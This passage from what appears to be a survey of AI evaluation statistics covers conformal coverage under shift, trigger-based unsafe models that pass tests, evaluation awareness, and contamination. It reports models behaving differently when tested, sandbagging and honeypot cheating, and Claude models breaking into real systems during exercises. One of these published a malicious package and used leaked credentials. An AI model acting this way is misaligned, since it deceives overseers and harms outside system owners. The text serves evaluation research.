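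*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses a shorter argument for the case where the calibration cases share one distribution and the future case comes independently from another. For a fixed threshold, the probability that a conformity score falls below it can differ between the two distributions by at most their total variation distance. With 90% coverage and a distance of 0.2, this guarantees only 70% coverage. The distance alone can't justify a higher figure, because coverage would fall to 70% if deployment replaced the easiest 20% of cases with ones that the prediction set always misses. The general theorem guarantees only about 54%, because swapping the future case with a calibration case changes the list in two places. For independent cases at distance d, the distance between the original and swapped lists can be as large as 2d −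 d², which is 0.36 when d is 0.2.

The loss is additive, so even a small distance can be many times larger than a limit on rare failures, as can a bound on the size of ED.

### Why the conformity scores matter more than the prompts

The theorem compares lists of residuals, which Barber and colleagues stress can give a much better bound than comparing the raw data. Applying the same function to two sets of data cannot increase the distance between them, and often greatly reduces it. In one of their examples, a regression on a time series, the distance between the residual lists shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, while the distance between the raw lists does not.

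An AI evaluation can therefore look artificial and still give a valid guarantee. Suppose every test prompt opens with a header that no user would type. The distance between test prompts and deployment prompts is then 1, so a bound based on the prompts guarantees nothing. But if the model ignores the header and the tasks are the same, the conformity scores have the same distribution in both settings and the full 90% guarantee holds. If the model does react, the distance between the two score distributions reflects how much the reaction affects the scores. That distance is the same whether or not the evaluator counts the header as part of the input.

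### Tighter distances

Total variation distance is still stricter than necessary because it compares probabilities for every event, while a conformal guarantee depends only on whether a score falls below a threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between two distributions' probabilities of a score at or below the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves that the coverage loss is at most this distance when the scores are independent and continuous and the calibration scores share one distribution.

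The improvement can be large. If the test's conformity scores are divided into ten equally likely bins, and in deployment 4% of all cases move from the first bin to the second, 4% from the third to the fourth, and so on, the total variation distance is 0.2 but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.04. Coverage of 86% is then guaranteed instead of 70%. Paul and Kuchibhotla give a more extreme example. The calibration scores are fixed numbers spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and the future score is uniform on that range. Each calibration score is at total variation distance 1 from the future score, so the older bound guarantees nothing. Their own bound, for a slightly more cautious threshold, subtracts 1.5 percentage points with 100 calibration cases.

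Little further improvement is possible without more assumptions. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) studies coverage for inputs with particular features and finds that the largest gap over all values of α converges to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Calibrating each group separately doesn't remove the problem either. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) compares pooled calibration with calibration by group, and neither controls the term for the shift within a group between calibration and deployment.

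The refinement doesn't help with a pass/fail test. When the loss can only be 0 or 1, both distances equal the absolute difference between the failure rates in testing and deployment. If the mix of tasks is the same in both, this difference is the size of ED. The bound then only guarantees that the deployment failure rate is at most the test failure rate plus the absolute difference between them, which is true of any two numbers.

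### Can an evaluator estimate the distance before release?

Estimating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance requires labelled cases from deployment. With 1,000 independent cases, an evaluator can estimate the distribution of deployment scores to within about 4.3 percentage points at every threshold, with 95% confidence. But the evaluator could then calibrate on those cases directly and would no longer need the bound. Total variation distance is even less practical because, as Correia and Louizos point out, estimating it requires the probability densities themselves.

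Their own method needs only unlabelled deployment inputs. A classifier gives a probability to every label, so the conformity score of every possible answer is known even when the true answer isn't. For each input, they take the lowest and highest of these scores. The distribution of the true scores must lie between the distributions of these two, which sets an upper limit on the coverage loss averaged over all values of α. They then weight the calibration cases to make this limit as small as possible. The mathematics comes from optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another.

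Correia and Louizos tested the method on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, using 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled damaged ones. At the highest level of damage, the usual 90% prediction sets covered 29.8% of cases. Estimated importance weights raised this to 48.2%, and the method raised it to 74.7%. A variant reached 84.0%. It replaces the lowest score with that of a label drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the highest with that of a label drawn at random, but the true scores don't always lie between these. The average set grew from 3 of the 1,000 possible labels to 151 with the method and 266 with the variant. Both versions improved coverage but did not restore the 90% guarantee, and Correia and Louizos warn that the correction can reduce coverage when there is little or no shift.

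With a pass/fail test, the lowest possible loss on every prompt is 0 and the highest is 1, so unlabelled deployment prompts show only that the failure rate lies between 0% and 100%. An evaluator could run the model on recorded prompts and grade the responses, but this repeats the replay experiment, and the model may recognise the replays as tests. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the same averaged loss by assuming that the conformity score changes at a limited rate as the input changes. If one phrase switches a model's behaviour, a small change in the input can change the score sharply, so such a bound would be weak for the models an evaluator most needs it for.

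Before release, the relevant deployment data don't exist, and the release may change them. Traffic to an earlier model is often the best substitute. Barber and colleagues recommend their method when the evaluator already has some idea of how the data depart from exchangeability. They leave open whether anyone can tell from the data alone that coverage is likely to hold.

### Two models that pass the same tests

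More tests of the same kind may not settle the matter. Srivastava's lower bound, which gave the 22-point error for rare natural prompts, rests on a two-point argument, a method statisticians associate with Lucien Le Cam. In such an argument, one finds two possibilities that the data can hardly distinguish but that have different answers to the question.

As before, a trigger sets off the unsafe behaviour. The trigger occurs in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of deployment inputs, and it raises the average loss, measured from 0 to 1, by the loss gap G. The evaluator runs m random tests.

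1. Imagine a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on inputs with the trigger, where the unsafe model's average loss is higher by G. In deployment, their average losses differ by δG.
2. All m tests miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, the evaluator sees the same evidence from both models.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which model the evaluator receives, and treat any estimate closer to the unsafe model's deployment loss as a guess that the model is unsafe. When the evidence is the same for both, the guess is wrong half the time. The overall chance of a wrong guess is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2.
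4. A wrong guess means that the estimate is off by at least half the difference between the models, or δG/2.

Multiplying the last two results gives a lower bound on the average error:

(δG/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The expected error is at least this large for at least one of the two models, however the evaluator turns the test results into an estimate. The constant in this bound can be made larger. When the two models give the same test results, their errors add up to at least δG, so a direct calculation gives a bound of (δG/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With δ = G = 1 and ε = 0, this is the 50-point error found earlier for a test that shares no prompts with deployment.

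With m = 1,000, ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.1 and G = 1, Srivastava's bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. If the safe model never fails, the unsafe one fails on 10% of deployment inputs but still has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. After 1,000 passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. That limit is correct for test inputs, where the unsafe model fails 0.01% of the time, but the model's failure rate in deployment is more than 30 times the limit.

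The next table gives the bound in percentage points for the same δ and G.

| Share of tests with the trigger (ε) | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 0.9 | under 0.001 |
| 0.001% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Making the trigger ten times as common in the test has almost the same effect as running ten times as many tests. The evaluator needs about 3/ε tests (30,000 in the example) for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. If ε is zero, running more tests does not reduce the error.

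Testing can also miss a trigger that is fairly common in the test if the model misbehaves only occasionally when the trigger is present. Suppose the trigger occurs in 1% of tests and in every deployment input, and the model fails on 1% of the inputs that contain it. The deployment failure rate is 1%, but the model fails only one test in 10,000 on average, so it again passes all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time.

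### Choosing the questions and looking inside

Real evaluators don't only draw prompts at random. A red team, for example, follows up on suspicious answers. For an evaluator who chooses each question in light of the earlier answers, Srivastava proves a weaker bound:

(εG/4)(1 − mε)

In the example this is 0.002 percentage points, about a thousandth of the bound for random tests. The proof assumes the trigger is placed on inputs at random, so however cleverly the evaluator chooses questions, each one has the same chance ε of containing it. But this also makes the trigger as rare in deployment as in the test, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good red team finding a trigger that is common in deployment, especially if the team knows what ordinary use looks like.

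Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for tasks such as arithmetic, where the claim is that the model is right on every input. If inputs are n bits long and the class of possible models is as broad as Boolean circuits of limited size, an evaluator needs on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries to distinguish a perfect model from one that errs on M inputs. With 40-bit inputs and a million errors, that is about a million queries, even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava adds that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have a trigger that every deployment input contains but that an evaluator with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding through queries alone.

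An evaluator with access to the model's internals may not have to wait for a failure. Srivastava considers a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs on which the trigger is active. Its quality γ is the share of triggered inputs that it flags minus the share of other inputs that it flags by mistake. To estimate the average deployment loss to within t, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, the theorem says that it is enough to have

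(18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and the same number from the test. If the probe flags 90% of triggered inputs and 10% of the others, γ is 0.8. For t = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 samples of each kind.

The formula seems too optimistic because it doesn't contain ε. The proof relies on estimating the loss on triggered inputs from test samples, but doesn't account for how few of those samples contain the trigger. With ε = 0.0001, 62,000 tests include about six triggered inputs, and the probe flags them along with about 6,200 false alarms. The estimate can work only if the graded samples contain many triggered inputs. If the evaluator can grade deployment samples, about 740 are enough to estimate the average loss to within five points without a probe.

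A probe is more useful for estimating δ, because the estimate requires deployment inputs but no grades. If the probe above flags 18% of deployment inputs, then δ is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10%, and the trigger can add at most ten percentage points to the average loss. The evaluator still has to know the probe's accuracy, which can only be measured with known examples of the triggered state.

### A worst case is not a forecast

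Srivastava's bounds concern the worst model in a class. They show that a model could pass the tests and fail in deployment, and that the tests would not expose it. They don't measure how likely a developer is to produce such a model, and Srivastava states that they don't imply typical trained models behave this way. An evaluator also can't compute the bound for an actual model, because ε and δ depend on a trigger that nobody has identified. The formula is more useful for planning, because an evaluator can name a suspected trigger, estimate how often it appears in the test, and calculate how many tests would be enough.

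The argument also assumes that the two models behave identically without the trigger, which may not be true of real models. If the unsafe model also fails on 0.3% of ordinary tests, 1,000 tests will reveal at least one failure 95% of the time. The evaluator then knows that the model isn't the perfectly safe one, though not how often it fails in deployment. On the other hand, the argument assumes that the model stays the same after testing, but developers often update their models. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues that black-box evaluation cannot guarantee alignment after an update.

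Evidence from outside the test can make the worst case improbable. Suppose an evaluator who knows how the developer trained the model thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the unsafe model in the example. After 1,000 clean tests, Bayes' rule lowers this chance to 0.91%. Since the unsafe model fails on 10% of deployment inputs, the expected deployment failure rate is about 0.09%. That may be acceptable, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from the initial 1% estimate, which the tests hardly changed. After 30,000 clean tests, the chance would be about 0.05%. If ε were zero, it would stay at 1% however many tests the model passed.

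## Do current models behave differently when tested, and by how much?

The unsafe model in the lower-bound argument passes every test and then fails in ordinary use. Whether real models resemble it is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread because researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean three different things. A model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, it may mention this in its output, and it may behave differently as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that these should be kept separate. Only a change in behaviour breaks a distribution-free guarantee. A model that recognises every test but responds exactly as it would to a real user has an Evaluation Differential (ED) of zero.

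### Can models recognise a test?

Much of the later work follows the pattern of Needham and colleagues (2025), who showed models transcripts of AI conversations, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Frontier models did clearly better than chance. The signs of an evaluation included evaluation jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting.

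Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, repeated the exercise on 500 chat transcripts with 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with the 0.819 they cite for human readers in Needham's study. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Making a model ten times larger added only about 0.07, and letting it reason first made no reliable difference. No model had more than 32 billion parameters, so these figures probably understate what the largest current models can do.

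Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by examining activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt. They used a linear probe, which finds a direction in these numbers along which test prompts and real prompts differ on average. The probe they chose for Llama-3.3-70B classified every prompt in a deception test about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those in a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and 81% of those in a role-playing test. It flagged only 37% of a fourth set, whose prompts were short and closer to real situations.

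In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau published a larger probe study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, covering six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and tested it on 100 real user messages and 100 questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Picking the best of many layers inflates the result, but a control with random directions did not reproduce it. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the distinction between testing and real use was present before any assistant training and became sharper with the first round of it.

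These probes may detect prompt layout rather than awareness of being tested. Benchmark questions tend to share a layout, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that linear probes mostly respond to that layout and fail on free-form prompts. Nayan and colleagues checked this on 5,733 prompts that paired each format (benchmark or casual) with each purpose (test or real). The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified nearly every benchmark-format prompt as a test, including those with a real purpose. Reactions to layout and to purpose both count towards ED, but a reaction to layout may be easier to repair because an evaluator can change the layout.

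The most informative figures for frontier models come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. Descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

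Partial recognition is easier for an evaluator to handle than total recognition. If these readings were accurate and behaviour depended only on the task and on recognition, the 74% of coding problems without signs of recognition would overlap with ordinary use. Importance weighting could then correct for the rest with little loss of precision, since 1,000 tests would have an effective sample size of about 755. But a method that invents details can also miss recognition, and the problems it doesn't flag may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

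### Do models say that they have noticed?

Models' answers show signs of test awareness much less often than their activations do. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had another model rate every answer from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for strategic adaptation. The share of answers rated above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's ratings of how test-like the prompts were never exceeded 0.19, roughly what a random direction produced. All the prompts came from one benchmark, which may have left too little variation for a strong correlation to appear.

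A model can also change its behaviour a lot when tested without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a trait so that researchers can study it. These models wrote Python type hints, optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds, more often in test-like contexts. The researchers resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The gap in type hints between test and deployment contexts was still 7.0 percentage points in their main model, a version of Nemotron, and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5. The experiment shows that a monitor for such mentions can miss a reaction completely, but because the researchers trained the habit in, it doesn't show how often this happens in models without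 such training.

In system cards, the safety documents released with frontier models, developers report spoken awareness of being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported it in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a broader category, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A low count of such remarks is therefore weaker evidence that Astra isn't reasoning this way than it would have been for the older model.

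### What happens when only the wording changes

The simplest way to measure a behavioural effect is to frame the same request in different ways. Nayan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, 2,587 matched pairs of prompts that described a task as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% under the real framing to 10.7% under the hypothetical one. Compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, and most of the difference was an increase in ambiguous answers. A test that reads as hypothetical would therefore make the model look less cautious than it is with real requests, although Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark results as too optimistic about safety.

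They then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, in the original wording and in four other framings. Of the 140 comparisons with the original wording, 21 were statistically significant. After their correction for multiple testing, about one of those 21 is likely to be a false alarm. The count depended heavily on the grading method, since an AI grader found 21 significant effects and a simple search for refusal phrases found only one.

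| Framing of the request | Average compliance, 35 models |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% |
| Academic | 18.1% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

The models were more careful when the prompt announced a grader, and also when it announced that the situation was real. Comparing these two framings comes closest to measuring ED, and the average difference between them is one point. Some individual models reacted much more strongly to the framing of the prompt. Compliance fell by as much as 44 points in one model under one of these two announcements, and rose by 30 points in Qwen2-7B when the prompt described a hypothetical situation. Because a guarantee covers one model, an evaluator testing one of the sensitive models can take little reassurance from the average over 35.

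Other studies have found little change in most models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and found that the damage showed as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

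A model's skill at detecting tests also does not reliably predict whether it reacts to them. Nayan and colleagues correlated measures of detection, behaviour and controllability, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. That correlation was strong (ρ = −0.79), with better detection associated with lower resistance to framing.

### Intervening on the model instead of the prompt

A weakness of framing experiments is that a prompt calling a situation hypothetical changes both whether the model sees the situation as a test and what it has reason to believe about the consequences. Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction found by a probe to the model's activations while it writes, which pushes the model towards or away from the state associated with tests. If this changes behaviour and random directions of the same size don't, the state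 is probably a cause of the behaviour.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) applied this to open-weight reasoning models in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. Steering changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Nayan and colleagues also changed performance on three tasks by steering, while steering in random directions had no effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an experiment on a frontier model, which is described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. We would expect this result if recognising the test had been restraining the model, and it implies a negative ED for misbehaviour.

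Steering results can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to undo the effect with steering. Their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The best feature they tried recovered about 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, which has no obvious connection to testing, recovered almost 22%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest deployment recovered 83%. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore good evidence about awareness only when unrelated directions have clearly smaller effects.

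A third approach is to edit the model's written reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, did this when studying how to train models not to scheme. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about the test and less common when they inserted it. The training had also reduced covert actions while making the models more aware of their situation. Some of that reduction may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, in which case it would not carry over fully to deployment.

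Knecht and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open-weight reasoning models but came to a different conclusion. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they found that inserting and removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers. The two results are compatible because the studies used different models and measured different outcomes. A covert action in a long task gives a model more chances to reconsider than an answer to a question does. Knecht and colleagues also tested the effect of the remarks, not of the recognition behind them. The type-hint experiment shows that a model can stop making any such remarks and still react to being tested, so a small effect from deleting them doesn't establish a small ED.

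### Awareness can make behaviour worse

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse, depending largely on the purpose it attributes to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divided Qwen3-32B's remarks into those that treated a harmful request as a test of ability and those that treated it as a test of limits. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its remarks treated the request as a test of ability. Two safety tests could therefore have EDs of opposite sign for the same model and the same behaviour.

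A model that believes it is being tested can also have less reason for restraint, because its actions seem to have no real consequences. This happened outside the laboratory in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

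To find out whether such beliefs mattered, Anthropic replayed another of the incidents, in which an internal research model had eventually recognised a real company and stopped. The researchers restarted the run at that point, wrote an opening line into the model's reasoning and let it take up to ten more actions. When they wrote that the environment was real, the model backed off every time. It backed off in 14% of replays with a neutral line, and never when they wrote that the environment was a simulation. For this model, at least in the middle of an attack, believing it was in a test increased harm. A harm rate measured in tests that the model recognised would then be an upper limit on its harm rate in deployment.

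Mythos 5 was harder to influence. Anthropic replayed the episode from shortly before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. This raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation is also suspect. Other copies of the model, shown the tool outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems, while the original had done so for about 1%. Anthropic concludes that the reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. If so, the behaviour partly produced the belief, and an evaluator can't infer the sign of ED from what the model said.

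Cues that aren't about testing can also change how a model behaves. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real because it treated the company as within the scope of the exercise. When Anthropic added a domain record showing an established business, the model still acted against the site in about two thirds of replays. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

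Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic hesitates to predict what they would do on real systems. The incidents complicate this further because a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation will behave there as it does in tests.

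### When evaluators decline to conclude

Evaluators of frontier models have become more cautious as models have become more aware of being tested. Apollo reported low rates of deception when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but couldn't rule out that this awareness was partly responsible (Fortune, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, 2025). In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations (Willison, 2025).

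In early 2026, Apollo declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But according to Heidari and colleagues, the model spoke about being tested so often that Apollo considered the results unreliable. Apollo's decision fits the classification of Vishwarupe and colleagues, under which a claim about this model's alignment was ED-undetermined.

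More recent system cards acknowledge the problem but do little to measure it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports significantly more spoken awareness of being tested than in earlier models and "only modest behavioral effects" so far. OpenAI says that such awareness limits what its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra can show. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated behavioural audit. A judge then scored how far recognition of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the interpretability readings tied recognition to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored in that range in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

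cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair. If the readings missed nothing, recognition could have changed the rate of any behaviour in the audit by up to 43 points in either direction, or by nothing at all if the choices it shaped didn't affect that behaviour. An evaluator can't adjust a safety limit with a range that wide.

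### From a measured gap to lost coverage

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced it from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a reminder to behave. A honeypot without the line is not ordinary use either, so the 27-point difference is only a proxy for ED.

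Suppose an evaluator calibrates a conformal threshold on runs of Fable 5.2 that contain the line. The conformity score measures how badly each run breaks the rules, and every cheating run scores higher than every honest one. With α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, the guarantee is that 90% of later runs will score at or below the threshold. Since 93% of the calibration runs are honest, the threshold falls among the honest runs. 90/93 of the honest runs, or 96.8%, score at or below it, and no cheating runs do.

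Without the line, only 66% of runs are honest. If the honest runs have the same distribution of scores as before, coverage falls to 0.968 × 66%, or about 64%, which is 26 points below the guaranteed 90%. That is almost the worst the total variation bound allows, because a distance of 0.27 permits coverage as low as 63%.

The same calculation gives a very different result for Fable 5.1. With the line, only 47% of its runs are honest, so the threshold has to accept 43 of every 53 cheating runs to reach 90% coverage. Without the line, 43% of its runs are honest. If scores within each group are again unchanged, coverage is 43% + 57% × 43/53, or about 89%. The guarantee almost holds for Fable 5.1, although the model cheats more than Fable 5.2 in both conditions and the threshold accepts about four out of five of its cheating runs.

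## What happens when the model has already seen the test?

A model that has already learned the answers can also do better on a test than in ordinary use, even if it does not recognise the test. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, breaks the fixed-function assumption. Training reduces the model's error on the items it trains on, so leaked items tend to have lower conformity scores than fresh ones. A future item's score is then no longer equally likely to fall in any place in the ranking. This is why split conformal prediction keeps its calibration set out of training.

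*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning on exact test items, answered 99.2% of those items correctly but only 65.6% of items held out from its training. Suppose an evaluator calibrates 90% prediction sets on the leaked items, and the resulting threshold admits only answers that the model assigns more than 50% probability. Each set then contains at most one answer, the model's top choice, so coverage on the held-out items can't exceed 65.6%.

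### A confidence interval around the wrong number

Leaks also distort a plain accuracy figure. If a is the accuracy on fresh items, b the accuracy on leaked items and λ the share of the test that has leaked, the expected score is

a + λ(b − a).

Suppose a model is 70% accurate on fresh items, but 200 of the 1,000 test items have leaked and it always gets those right. Its expected score is 76%. At that score, the two-sided Hoeffding bound gives a 95% interval of 71.7% to 80.3% (±4.3 points), which excludes the model's 70% accuracy on fresh items. The arithmetic is correct, but it estimates accuracy on a mix of leaked and fresh items that users won't encounter.

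With more items, the interval shrinks around the same wrong number.

| Test items, 20% leaked | 95% interval around a score of 76% | Chance that the interval contains 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.4% to 89.6% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 71.7% to 80.3% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 74.6% to 77.4% | practically zero |

The smallest test keeps its nominal guarantee only because its interval is so wide.

If leaks never make the model do worse on the test, they can only bias its score upward, so the upper end of the interval remains valid. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is therefore reassuring even if some items have leaked. But a claim that a model is accurate enough for medical use depends on the lower end, which is no longer valid.

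Leaks matter less when the test is used to set an upper limit on a rare failure rate, as long as many prompts are fresh. If a model passes 3,000 safety prompts but had already learned the right response to 600 of them, the other 2,400 give an upper limit of 0.125% on its failure rate, compared with 0.1% for a clean test. If only 150 prompts are fresh, the limit rises to 2%.

### Deleting or reweighting the leaked items

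An evaluator who knows which 200 items leaked can delete them. The model's expected score on the other 800 is 70%, with an interval of 4.8 points on either side. Deletion is a form of importance weighting, with a weight of 0 for leaked items and 1.25 for fresh ones. The overlap condition holds here because the fresh items resemble those in deployment.

Deleting the leaked items is not enough if they differ in difficulty from the rest. Suppose a test has 500 easy items and 500 hard ones, and the model would get 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right if it hadn't seen any of them. If 200 easy items leak, deleting them leaves 300 easy items and 500 hard ones, and the expected score drops from 70% to 65%. Giving each remaining easy item a weight of 5/3 restores the correct 70%. To do this, the evaluator has to know which items are easy, and can't learn it from the contaminated model's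 answers. If all 500 easy items had leaked, no weighting of the hard items could make up for their loss.

The list of leaked items may also be wrong. If a search of the training data finds 160 of the 200 leaked items and flags nothing else, the 40 that remain raise the expected score to 71.4%, which is a small error. However, many detectors flag items on which the model is unusually confident, and models tend to be more confident when they are right. A detector that finds all 200 leaked items but also flags 80 fresh ones that the model answered correctly would reduce the score to 66.7%, which underestimates the model.

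### How much do leaks raise scores?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean reasoning examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. On two of the six benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and Minerva Math, it also beat a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples. It still missed nearly half the questions it had trained on, so assuming that a model always answers leaked items correctly can be too pessimistic. But every item had leaked, so deleting the leaked items would leave nothing to score.

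*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) reports a broader experiment on 50 pairs of models and benchmarks. In the mild version, models trained on the test items mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples, as might happen by accident, while in the intensive version they trained on the test items alone for three passes. Accuracy rose in the vast majority of cases. The models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, so a general quality check would not have revealed the leak.

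Leaked test items can inflate two models' scores without changing which model ranks higher. Suppose two models have accuracies of 70% and 60% on unseen items, and both always answer the leaked 20% of a test correctly. They score 76% and 68%, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. If the items leak only to the weaker model, it scores higher than the stronger one once more than a quarter of the test has leaked.

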